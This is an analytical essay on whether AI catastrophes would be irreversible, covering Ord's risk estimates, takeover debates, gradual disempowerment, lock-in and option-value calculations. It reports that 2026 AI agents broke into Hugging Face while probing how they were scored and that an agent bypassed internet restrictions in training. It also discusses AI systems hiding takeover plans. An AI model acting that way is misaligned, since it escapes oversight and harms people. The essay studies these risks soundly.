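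The argument doesn't settle how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. Suppose one danger has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe, another has a 1 in 10 million chance, and either catastrophe would cost a million units. Removing the first danger is worth up to 100,000 units, while removing the second is worth up to a tenth of a unit. Trial and error fails equally for both, so we can't use its failure to decide which danger to spend money on.

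Acting on weaker evidence also means more false alarms. If people take precautions against every danger with a 5% chance of being real, about 19 in 20 of those precautions will turn out to be unnecessary. That is acceptable if each precaution is a month of extra testing, but much less so if it is a ban on a useful technology.

### An asymmetry between two mistakes

Ord's next argument is for people who aren't sure that we have a duty to protect humanity's future. If they protect it and there is no such duty, they waste resources that could have gone to other good causes. If they neglect it and the duty is real, they permanently fail in what Ord says "could well be our most important duty" (quoted in The New York Review of Books). The second mistake is far worse, so he thinks people should protect the future despite their doubts.

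Ord gives several reasons to take the duty seriously. A catastrophe would harm people alive today, deprive future generations of good lives, and waste what past generations worked to hand down. Risking one is also imprudent, and we may be the only rational beings in the universe. Because these reasons differ, someone who rejects one or two of them may still find the duty fairly plausible.

How plausible does it need to be? Suppose that protecting the future costs 10 units and that failing in a real duty costs 1,000. To keep things simple, suppose also that protection always works and that neglect always ends in catastrophe:

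| | The duty is real | There is no duty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | −10 | −10 |
| Neglect | −1,000 | 0 |

If p is someone's credence (their degree of confidence) that the duty is real, protecting scores −10 and neglecting scores −1,000p, so protecting is better when p is above 1%. Someone with a credence of 0.5% should choose neglect. The asymmetry therefore lowers the credence needed to justify protecting, but does not eliminate the threshold.

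In practice, a protective step only makes catastrophe somewhat less likely. If d is the reduction in its probability, the threshold becomes:

p = cost ÷ (d × loss)

With the loss still at 1,000, the threshold changes quickly:

| Cost of protecting | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 percentage points | 1% |
| 10 | 10 percentage points | 10% |
| 50 | 10 percentage points | 50% |
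| 200 | 10 percentage points | None is high enough |

In the last row, even someone certain of the duty should refuse, because they would give up 200 for an expected benefit of 100. So the asymmetry argument doesn't automatically hold when protection requires a very large sacrifice. A defender can restore it by assuming a far larger loss, such as Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, but the argument may then depend on a tiny credence in the duty or a tiny reduction in risk.

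Calling the money wasted also understates the good it could have done. Ord used to work mainly on global poverty, and he founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The New York Review of Books credits their donations for malaria nets with saving more than two thousand lives. If they had spent that money on protecting the future instead, the resulting malaria deaths would have been irreversible too. A reviewer in the Australian Book Review suspects that people facing starvation or civil war have no time to consider humanity's long-term survival. This is a good reason not to ask them to pay for protecting it, but a weaker reason to excuse rich countries from paying.

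Ord's practical proposals are cheap. According to the New York review, the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its annual output on preventing technological self-destruction, and he suggests raising this to about what people spend on ice cream. At that price the asymmetry argument seems convincing, since even modest credence in the duty would justify the spending. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would cost far more, so its supporters would also need to show that it would greatly reduce the risk.

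### Leaving the choice to later generations

Ord also thinks that our generation should avoid settling questions it doesn't yet understand. He wants humanity to first reach "existential security", a state where existential risk is low and stays low. Humanity could then spend a long time working out what kind of future would be best, a period he calls the Long Reflection. It would try to bring that future about only after this reflection.

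Ord also uses irreversibility to answer people who doubt that extinction would be bad. Some philosophers accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that it is bad to create a miserable life but not good to create a happy one. On this view, a peaceful extinction might be an improvement, because it would prevent many miserable lives and the missing happy ones wouldn't count as a loss. Ord replies that we can't be certain the view is correct. Humanity could still choose a peaceful extinction later if it became convinced of the view, but nobody could correct the mistake if humanity had died out and the view was false.

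The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that survival can close off options too. Humanity might survive but enter a permanent dystopia that it could not escape even through extinction. Moral uncertainty makes this problem worse, because on some views no number of happy lives can make up for certain kinds of suffering.

Suppose survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth 1,000, a 30% chance of one worth −1,000, and a 10% chance of one worth nothing. The expected value of survival is then 600 − 300 = 300, so it is better than extinction, which is worth zero. If the bad future is twice as bad, the expected value of survival falls to 600 − 600 = 0. The reviewer accepts that the full calculation may favour avoiding extinction, but perhaps only narrowly.

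Ord can fairly answer that he never recommended survival on any terms, because he counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe. This defends reducing existential risk as a whole, but not a policy that makes extinction less likely and dystopia more likely. AI policy may face that choice more than most policy areas do, since the reviewer thinks dystopia makes up a larger share of the risk from AI than of other risks. If a government prevented extinction by using AI to take permanent control of everyone, it would leave later generations very few choices.

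The argument also assumes that later generations will be able to use the options we leave them. A peaceful extinction, for example, would need something like a worldwide agreement to stop having children, which is hard to imagine. The value of waiting depends on how likely people are to learn something and act on it. Still, Ord's advice is sensible whenever a decision would be permanent and postponing it would do little harm.

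### How Ord uses probabilities

None of these arguments leads Ord to do without probabilities. He gives an estimate for each source of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, and says in *The Precipice* that he would "love to be pinned down" so that others can improve on his figures. These are his 2020 estimates, along with the changes he described in 2024:

| Source of risk | 2020 estimate | Change by 2024 |
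|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | No estimate |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | No estimate |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | No estimate |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | No estimate |
| Total | 1 in 6 | No new figure |

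If the separate risks are independent, they combine to about 18%, close to Ord's total of 1 in 6. Without AI, they would combine to about 9%.

The figures rest on very different evidence. Humanity has survived natural risks for about 2,000 centuries. If those risks had been 1 in 200 per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been 0.995²⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 20,000, so the true figure is almost certainly lower. But the nuclear age was only 75 years old when Ord's book came out. Even at a risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have had an 87% chance of surviving those years, so we can infer little about the risk from its survival.

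For AI, Ord had to rely on judgement, including the views of AI researchers, and he called this the most speculative case for a major risk in the book. The New York reviewer thinks Ord reached his estimate of 1 in 10 by combining a 50% chance that AI surpasses human intelligence this century with a 1 in 5 chance that this ends in catastrophe. If that is right, a reader who accepts the 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe but puts the chance of AI surpassing human intelligence at 90% would get 18%.

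Ord then uses the estimates to rank the risks. AI and climate change could both in principle cause an existential catastrophe, but he ranks AI higher because he estimates that it is a hundred times as likely to do so. The ranking doesn't cover lesser disasters, which he considers much more likely to result from climate change. In talks, he has added that people should also consider how tractable and neglected a risk is.

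In his 2024 talk, Ord said that none of his figures had "moved that far", and that he had usually rounded them to the nearest factor of ten. He thought the climate risk had fallen, partly because countries were on course to emit less than in the worst scenarios, which made the world safer. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range for how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which he took to mean that the world had been safer all along. He thought the nuclear risk had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, as arms control weakened and funding for work on nuclear peace collapsed.

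His view of AI was more complicated. Governments were taking the risk more seriously, but the largest technology companies had begun racing each other. He saw some hope in the shift from game-playing systems to language models, because the new systems had learned a lot about human values and weren't inherently agents pursuing goals. In the November 2025 interview *Toby Ord – Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he said that further training had made them more like agents again, which he found "quite sad". He also called the case for existential risk from AI "certainly less speculative now", although progress might still stall or alignment might prove easier than people feared. A less speculative case doesn't necessarily mean a higher probability, since better evidence can leave an estimate unchanged.

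### Objections to the estimates

The Notre Dame reviewer points out that there is little hard evidence about unprecedented events, and that a more sceptical reader could put the total risk at 1 in 1,000 instead of Ord's 1 in 6. The lower risk would still be serious, because if the catastrophe were extinction, it would mean about eight million expected deaths among people now alive. But it would justify much less spending than Ord's figure, so the disagreement matters even to people who accept all three of his arguments.

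Ord warns readers not to treat his numbers as objective or precise. He says they show the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that means a range of about 3% to 30%. The online essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls even this range surprisingly narrow. One commenter replied that Ord had probably just rounded to the nearest power of ten, which can change a number by a factor of about three at most. That doesn't explain figures such as 1 in 30, and the size of a rounding error doesn't measure how wrong the original judgement was.

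The essay also describes an ambiguity in the term "unaligned AI", which might mean only systems that seize power for their own ends, or might also include systems that obey a malicious operator or make catastrophic mistakes while trying to help. If Ord meant only the first kind, his total for AI should be higher than 1 in 10.

Other commenters thought his estimates were too high. One argued that it is very hard to kill everyone, including people in remote villages and submarines, and that we should expect smaller disasters of the same kind far more often than extinction. The first point is partly weakened because Ord counts some catastrophes that leave survivors as existential. Another commenter replied to the second point that an AI system able and motivated to kill 10% of humanity could probably kill everyone, so there might be no smaller disasters first. The essay's author was unconvinced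 and thought that many AI catastrophes could stop well short of killing everyone. Evidence about who is right would affect both Ord's estimate and his argument about trial and error.

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people who had studied existential risk typically put the total risk this century at 10–20%, and Ord's 1 in 6 falls within that range. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because one of the few earlier surveys came from the Oxford institute where Ord worked, and colleagues tend to influence each other's guesses.

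### How much should the present sacrifice?

The New York reviewer accepts that people in the far future count as much as we do, but worries that Ord's reasoning would require unlimited sacrifice. If a century of civilisation has value V and the risk of extinction is always 1 in 6 per century, humanity can expect to last six centuries, so its future is worth 6V. Permanently halving the risk would double this to 12V. Removing every human-made risk would leave only a natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, and raise the value to 10,000V. Each reduction is worth more than the last, so the reviewer thinks Ord's reasoning would have us keep reducing risk until we went bankrupt.

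These gains depend on the reductions being permanent. If people halved the risk for this century only, humanity could expect to last 1 + (11/12 × 6) = 6.5 centuries, a gain of half a century. Even removing this century's risk entirely would add only one century. Anyone who asks for a huge sacrifice on these grounds must therefore show that the reduction in risk will last.

A permanent sacrifice also makes each century worth less. If people gave up 10% of every century's value to halve the risk to 1 in 12, the future would be worth 0.9 × 12V = 10.8V. If they gave up 60% to cut the risk to 1 in 24, it would be worth only 0.4 × 24V = 9.6V. Beyond some point, then, further sacrifice isn't worthwhile, at least when every generation has to make it. Ord rejects giving up technological progress because he thinks humanity needs risky technologies such as AI to flourish.

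The objection is harder to answer when one generation makes the sacrifice for everyone else. If people today could secure a future worth 10,000V by giving up the whole value of their own century, then by this calculation they should. The reviewer's alternative comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that many of our projects would lose their point if humanity were about to die out. On this view, we should protect the future far enough ahead for our own lives to make sense and leave the rest to later generations. That limits the sacrifice, but it would also give us little reason to avoid something certain to kill everyone in ten thousand years.

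### Is the argument asking for less proof or for no estimate?

Someone who follows Ord can reasonably say that we shouldn't wait for an AI system to escape human control before we prepare for it. They are asking for a lower standard of proof, but they still need to give a rough estimate of the danger and of how much their proposal would reduce it. Without these estimates, nobody can tell whether the proposal is worth adopting.

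Someone else might say that the likelihood of losing control of AI doesn't matter, since we could never recover from it. Anyone who would recommend the same policy whether the chance were one in ten or one in ten million is relying on possibility alone. They can't cite Ord's ranking in support, because he puts AI first as the most likely cause of existential catastrophe.

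## Checking whether an AI outcome would be irreversible

Every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can never get those hours back. An argument that AI needs special caution because its effects are irreversible has to use a narrower sense of the word.

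Sunstein finds two narrower meanings of irreversibility. One is a loss of flexibility, where people make a choice they can't later change and so can't act on what they learn in the meantime. The other is the loss of something unique, such as a species of tiger, which people don't value on the same scale as money. He adds that a unique thing needn't be infinitely valuable.

Human extinction would be irreversible both as a loss of flexibility and as a loss of something unique. A government that let AI systems run its army and could never take back command would mainly lose flexibility. If AI translation led a small community to abandon its language, the world would lose something unique, but that would not be an existential catastrophe.

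Irreversibility also comes in degrees. People can often restore developed land or regrow a forest if they are willing to pay and wait, so the useful question is usually how much money and time it would take to undo a harm. The answer depends partly on how narrowly someone describes the act. A government can never undo its decision to build a highway in May, but it can replace the highway later. Similarly, an agency that lets an AI system assess benefit claims can't undo the hardship from this year's wrong refusals, but it can give the job back to its staff next year.

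Permanence alone doesn't justify special precautions, just as it doesn't for a smashed vase. Sunstein treats permanence as "a kind of amplifier" of harms that are already serious.

### Released model weights

An AI developer can do something irreversible without causing an irreversible disaster. The simplest case is releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Once other people have downloaded the file, the developer can't make them all delete it. If 10,000 people have a copy and each has an independent 99.9% chance of deleting it on request, the chance that no copy survives is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

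The release of a model's weights becomes irreversible within hours or days, and ordinary experience with digital files is good evidence for that. But the harm may still be reversible. A model that helps criminals find flaws in software becomes less dangerous once engineers have fixed those flaws, even though the criminals still have the model. If a released model helped someone make a pathogen that killed everyone, the catastrophe would be permanent because everyone had died. So someone who objects to a release because nobody can recall the weights still has to describe the harm and explain why people couldn't defend against it or recover from it.

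### What makes each kind of catastrophe permanent

Bostrom and Ord classify existential catastrophes differently. Bostrom's classes depend on whether humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the most that anyone could feasibly achieve. Ord sorts catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation in a terrible form. The two schemes match roughly as follows:

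| Bostrom's class | Ord's nearest category | What would make it permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Extinction | Nobody is left to rebuild |
| Permanent stagnation before maturity | Unrecoverable collapse, or dystopia if civilisation survives | Survivors can't rebuild, civilisation keeps collapsing, or a stable regime blocks progress |
| Flawed realisation: maturity with a fault that ruins most of its value | Unrecoverable dystopia | Nobody can feasibly put the fault right |
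| Subsequent ruination: a good start at maturity, then ruin | Any of the three | Later events destroy the good prospects for ever |

Human extinction is the clearest example of an irreversible outcome, but another civilisation could eventually replace ours. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. On those figures, the chance that nobody replaces us is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than if nobody would replace us.

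These are guesses, and Bostrom gives reasons to put the chance of a good replacement lower. A catastrophe that killed us might well kill the great apes too, and an intelligent species that replaced us might not have the other qualities we value. Even a good replacement would not help the people who died.

Permanent collapse is harder to explain. Bostrom says that people would probably rebuild civilisation even after a global nuclear war destroyed it, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to say why people wouldn't rebuild. A never-ending cycle of collapses is even less likely, because it requires a cause that destroys civilisation without killing everyone, and does so every time people rebuild, whatever they have learned from earlier attempts.

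Because the future could be so long, it is hard to show that a loss would be permanent. If survivors had a 1% chance of recovering each century, the chance that they still hadn't recovered after 1,000 centuries would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Over the billion years that Earth may stay habitable, even a one-in-a-million chance per century would almost certainly lead to recovery. A dark age of 100,000 years would be appalling, but it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe if people fully recovered. For the loss to be permanent, the chance of recovery per century has to be practically zero or keep shrinking.

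### Takeover and the first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a period before any AI system could kill everyone and a period after. They write that in the later period, a superintelligence "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed" (quoted from their book in a comment on the LessWrong post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*). On their account, recovery becomes impossible when a system that can defeat everyone who might stop it starts to act, because nobody could then retrain it or switch it off.

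A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) defines a critical try as one that is likely to prevent further tries. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, people can send a mission to deflect it, watch what happens, and send another if time allows. If they rely on a shield close to Earth, they only find out whether it works when the asteroid hits it. Launching a superintelligence is more like relying on the shield, because a failure would likely leave no chance to try again.

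The argument also needs two other claims to be true, that developers will build a system this powerful and that tests on weaker systems won't tell them enough. The evidence for both is much weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares support the second claim with an analogy. Suppose you want to know whether your co-worker Bob would make a safe dictator of your country, so you make him mock dictator of your town. He may behave well because the townspeople can still beat him up. Similarly, an AI system that can't win a fight with humanity has little reason to start one, so its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do if it could win.

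Yudkowsky also uses cases from engineering. *Irretrievability* describes the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that went silent in 1993 after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Nobody could fly out to repair it. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted.

The case shows that capable engineers can fail when they get only one attempt, but not how often they do. One commenter pointed out that both sides in a war get only one attempt, and one side often succeeds. We can't infer the probability of failure from the number of attempts alone.

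One participant in the discussion of *A non-review*, who works on alignment, thinks the analogy with Bob leaves out the most important part of AI development. Companies will employ a series of Bobs, first as interns, then as managers, and perhaps later as mayors and governors, rather than promote one Bob from mock dictator to real dictator. If later Bobs were going to betray people, he expects earlier ones to fail visibly and on a growing scale. He finds it unlikely that one generation of models would hide its goals and wait for a later generation to act on them. Humanity could still ignore the failures, but it would then have missed many chances to fix the problem.

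Other participants replied that a system planning a takeover would have good reason to hide its plans until it could win. Developers might improve their monitoring after every failure they noticed and still not know whether it would catch a system that had a real chance of taking over. But one of these participants allowed that an AI system with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway, because it expected more powerful rivals to appear later. A failed attempt would be an unusually clear warning.

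The two sides disagree less than it sometimes seems. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often confuses the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything from earlier failures. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky's defenders say he has only ever denied that people will learn *enough*.

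How much is enough? Suppose an AI system could have ten different faults, each with an independent 20% chance of leading to a successful takeover if nobody fixes it:

- If developers fix none of them, humanity's chance of avoiding takeover is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.
- If seven faults show up in weaker systems and developers fix those, the chance is 0.8³, or about 51%.
- If nine show up and developers fix those, the chance is 80%.

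Learning from earlier failures makes a large difference here, even though nobody can repeat the last test. A 20% chance of takeover is still terrible. The disagreement is about how many serious faults appear only in systems strong enough to take over, and nobody can reliably count those in advance.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Several recent failures are evidence about whether developers get useful warnings. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent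 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped the run (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

These incidents support the view that serious failures will appear before fatal ones. People took the first steps toward learning from them. They noticed and contained the incidents and published detailed accounts, and OpenAI paused some of its work.

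The two failures at OpenAI came about ten weeks apart, so whatever the company changed after July did not prevent another agent from getting past its controls. The victim of the July attack also disclosed it before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. The agents could not stop people from shutting them down, so containing them is little evidence about whether anyone could contain a system that could resist shutdown. The incidents make it harder to claim that no warnings will arrive, but they don't show that developers will respond to warnings well enough.

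### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI system attempting a takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they cannot function without people. For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore have to please wage earners, and governments depend on taxpayers.

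If AI systems did most of the work, both these pressures would weaken. A government that got most of its money from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Firms that kept close human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't. Citizens might try to protect themselves through politics, but the companies gaining from automation could use their new wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

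This could happen without people becoming poorer. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 6%, workers' total pay would stay the same (10 × 6% = 60% of the original economy). But workers would have much less say in what the economy produced, because others would do most of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme scenario, AI systems also outbid people for land and energy, so that many people struggle to meet basic needs.

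On this account, recovery becomes impossible when people no longer have enough economic, political or cultural power to reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues explain that this loss might last because a state that didn't rely on people could carry on without meeting their basic needs. Even the worst governments of the past relied on human workers and soldiers, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet those needs.

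The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Some oil-rich monarchies raise little tax from their citizens and give them little say in government, which fits the explanation. But these monarchies still need people to staff the army and the police, so we can't learn from them what would happen to a state that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that we have never seen societies run without human labour. They also don't say what level of automation would make recovery impossible, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate that yet.

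*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. In one such account, AI gradually weakens economic and political systems, making them more likely to collapse. But such a collapse might also stop companies from building chips and data centres. This could interrupt disempowerment before people had lost the power to reverse it, although the collapse itself would do a great deal of harm.

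### Slow diffusion and resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a more general reason to expect recovery. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to turn new methods into products and to change how they work. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, since a system normally has to work well in less important jobs first. People who design or use a system badly should therefore usually find out while the damage is still limited.

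Narayanan and Kapoor also want policy to make societies more resilient, meaning better able to absorb and recover from any kind of harm. They prefer this to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, which could leave everyone dependent on a small number of points of failure.

Slow adoption would help with gradual disempowerment but wouldn't necessarily prevent it. One commenter on *Irretrievability* uses control theory to describe the general problem: people lose control of a system when it goes off course faster than they can correct it. In gradual disempowerment, people also become less able to correct the system as they lose influence.

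For example, suppose human influence over society has a score of 100 today and automation reduces it by 2 points a year. Suppose also that people making a full effort could win back 3% of their remaining influence each year. At a score of 100, they could win back 3 points a year, more than they lose. Below a score of about 67, they could win back less than 2 points a year, so even a full effort would only slow the decline. Without that effort, society would pass this point after about 17 years.

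If automation reduced people's influence by only 1 point a year, they could still reverse the decline until their score fell to 33, which would take about 67 years. Halving the speed therefore gives them four times as long to act. The figures are invented, but they show why the pace of adoption matters so much and why a slow decline can still become irreversible if people do nothing.

The argument from slow adoption is weaker when applied to takeover. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a developer's own evaluation, so no hospital or bank had to adopt them first. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that those agents were far from able to take over the world, and that a system would need control of real resources to do it. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is how much harm a system could do before anyone chose to rely on it.

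### Effects that wash out and institutions that might not

Some people doubt that anything short of extinction has permanent effects, a view that *Beyond Existential Risk* calls persistence scepticism. They think dictatorships, world wars and changes in moral values seem momentous at the time, but that their effects fade over the long run. History gives this view some support, since no empire has lasted forever. So does the earlier arithmetic about recovery, because even a tiny chance of escape per century adds up over a very long future.

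Someone who doubts that the values of whoever is in charge can persist can't easily make an exception for AI takeover. If AI systems killed everyone, they would probably build a civilisation of their own. To make the exception, the sceptic would have to say that the AI civilisation would stay worse than ours for a very long time, which means accepting that its values can persist. And if the values of AI systems can persist, it is hard to see why those of a human dictatorship with the same technology couldn't.

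MacAskill replies to the sceptics that constant change in the past doesn't guarantee it in the future. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles in a slot. In the Forethought essay, he lists what has kept history changing. Rulers die, they can't control what their successors believe, foreign rivals defeat them, and new technology upsets their plans. Advanced AI could weaken all of these.

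Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe the most detailed mechanism in *AGI and Lock-in*, which MacAskill summarises. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. Suppose one country or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever. Its leaders could:

1. build an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution;
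2. put it in charge of robot soldiers and police, which would also stop anyone from building disloyal ones;
3. store copies of it in many places, so that nobody could destroy them all;
4. reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions still had the same goal.

MacAskill compares the fourth step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

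An AGI that enforced a constitution indefinitely would produce lock-in, meaning that civilisation would enter a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Recovery would fail once enforcement no longer depended on people who could die, change their minds or refuse an order, and once no outside power could intervene. Some of the evidence for this scenario is solid, since computers already make exact copies of files, but nobody has shown that they can give an AGI a goal as complicated as a constitution and keep that goal from changing. The scenario also requires alignment to work extremely well, whereas an AI takeover happens because alignment fails, so someone can worry about both but can't assume that both would happen to the same system.

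The leaders might also keep the power to change the constitution but never use it. MacAskill points out that such cases are among the main ones people have in mind when they talk about lock-in, even though escape is technically possible. If only the leaders can undo the outcome and they want it to last, everyone else has no feasible way to change it.

### How short-term power could become permanent

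People could lose their last chance to prevent lock-in well before the technology for it exists. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for only ten years, but use that time to secure the next 20, and then the 40 after that. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the regime had a 10% chance of falling in each stage, it would have about a 35% chance of surviving the first ten stages, which would take about 10,000 years. If the risk instead halved at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

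So the arithmetic that made permanent collapse look unlikely can also favour permanence if the chance of escape falls quickly enough. We can only guess whether it would fall that quickly. A regime that removes one threat may create another, such as a dispute over who controls the AGI.

Space settlement could have a similar effect without a dictator. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that the enormous distances between stars might let a group defend its star system even against a much stronger attacker. The first groups to claim stars could then keep them indefinitely. This argument depends on military technology that nobody has built, so it is weaker evidence than the ability to copy software.

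Supporters of these ideas are fairly open about the uncertainty. MacAskill says he isn't confident that such events will happen, though he and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Holden Karnofsky used lock-in when arguing that this could be the most important century in history, then called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation couldn't rule for ever, because it would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. That may be right, but a regime that lasted a billion years would still take up most of the future on which Bostrom based his lower estimate of 10¹⁶ lives.

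### Asking why recovery would fail

An argument that an AI outcome would be irreversible should explain why recovery would fail, including who would want to reverse the outcome, what would stop them, and why that obstacle would last. The takeover argument covers all three points clearly, but its starting conditions are disputed. The argument about gradual disempowerment is vaguer about when people would lose the power to recover. Many shorter arguments only call the outcome permanent, without explaining why.

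Suppose someone puts the chance that AI helps a dictator seize a major country at 20%, and counts this as an existential risk because the dictatorship would never end. Past dictatorships have ended through war, revolt or the dictator's death, so we should ask why this one wouldn't. AI systems might run the army and the police and keep enforcing the dictator's rules after his death, but this explanation applies only if the regime has this technology and no foreign rival could defeat it. If one in ten such dictatorships would meet both conditions, the existential risk is 2%. The other 18% is the chance of a terrible government that people could eventually replace.

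## Working out what it is worth to keep an option open

Someone who can take a step now or later should compare taking it now with waiting, as well as with never taking it. If the step is irreversible and people will know more later, waiting can be better even when the step looks worthwhile on today's evidence. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, derived the value of keeping an option open when deciding whether to develop wild land, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a valley for a dam. If it builds the dam and then learns that the valley was worth more as wilderness, it can't get the wilderness back, but if it waits and learns that the wilderness was worth little, it can still build. A calculation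 based on today's average estimates leaves out the advantage of being able to act on what it learns. The result holds even for a government that has no dislike of risk and simply maximises expected value.

### A two-period example

Suppose an AI system would yield 10 units in each of two periods if it is safe, and would cause a total loss of 200 if it is dangerous. The chance that it is dangerous is 5%. The developer can deploy it now, or test it for one period and then deploy it only if it is safe. Assume for the moment that the tests cost nothing and always give the right answer:

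Deploy now: (0.95 × 20) − (0.05 × 200) = 19 − 10 = 9  
Wait: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

In a single choice between deploying now and never deploying, deploying now is better, with a value of 9 rather than zero. Waiting is slightly better than deploying now, because the developer gives up 10 units if the system is safe but avoids a loss of 200 if it isn't. In practice, those 10 units might include lives the system would have saved.

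Waiting is better here because the loss is permanent. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous system after the first period and so suffer only half the loss, deploying now would be worth 19 − 5 = 14, and waiting would be a mistake.

So would waiting when the danger is unlikely enough. The break-even probability, at which the two options have equal expected value, is 10 ÷ 210, or about 4.8%:

| Chance of danger | Deploy now | Wait and test |
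|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.6 | 9.8 |
| 5% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 7% | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| 10% | −2 | 9 |

In the one-off calculation, deployment stops being worthwhile only when the probability of the loss reaches 20 ÷ 220, or about 9.1%. Someone who ignores the option to wait will therefore deploy too early if the probability is between 4.8% and 9.1%. Below 4.8%, they are right to deploy now, even though the possible loss is just as permanent.

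The tests won't be perfect, of course. If they expose only half of dangerous systems, the developer who waits will still deploy a dangerous one 2.5% of the time:

Wait, with weak tests: (0.95 × 10) − (0.025 × 200) = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5

Deploying now is worth 9, so it is clearly better. At a 5% chance of danger, the tests have to catch at least 95% of dangerous systems to justify waiting. At 7% they have to catch about two thirds, and at 9% about half. False alarms also lower the value of waiting. If the tests caught every dangerous system but also rejected one safe system in ten, waiting would be worth 8.55, and deploying now would again be better.

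Irreversibility changes the answer in this example, but its effect depends entirely on estimates of how likely the danger is and how much people will learn by waiting. (What to do when nobody can supply a figure like the 5% is a separate problem.) The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a guide for governments, makes the same point about ignorance in general. People gain nothing by delay unless they can resolve their ignorance, and how much they gain then is an empirical question.

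### Paying for flexibility

Sunstein turned this reasoning into advice for regulators, which he called the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a loss would be irreversible and regulators are unsure when it might happen or how likely it is, they should be willing to pay for the flexibility to act later, up to the option value of waiting.

This principle is far more moderate than the strong precautionary principle that Sunstein criticised, because it limits how much a regulator should give up to keep an option open. In the example, waiting is worth 0.5 units more than deploying now when the chance of danger is 5%, and 4.7 units more when it is 7%. If running the tests uses up 3 units of value, a regulator should require them at 7% but not at 5%. Nobody can measure this probability precisely, and a two-point difference can reverse the decision, so a regulator who applies the principle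 will often be unsure whether the option is worth keeping open.

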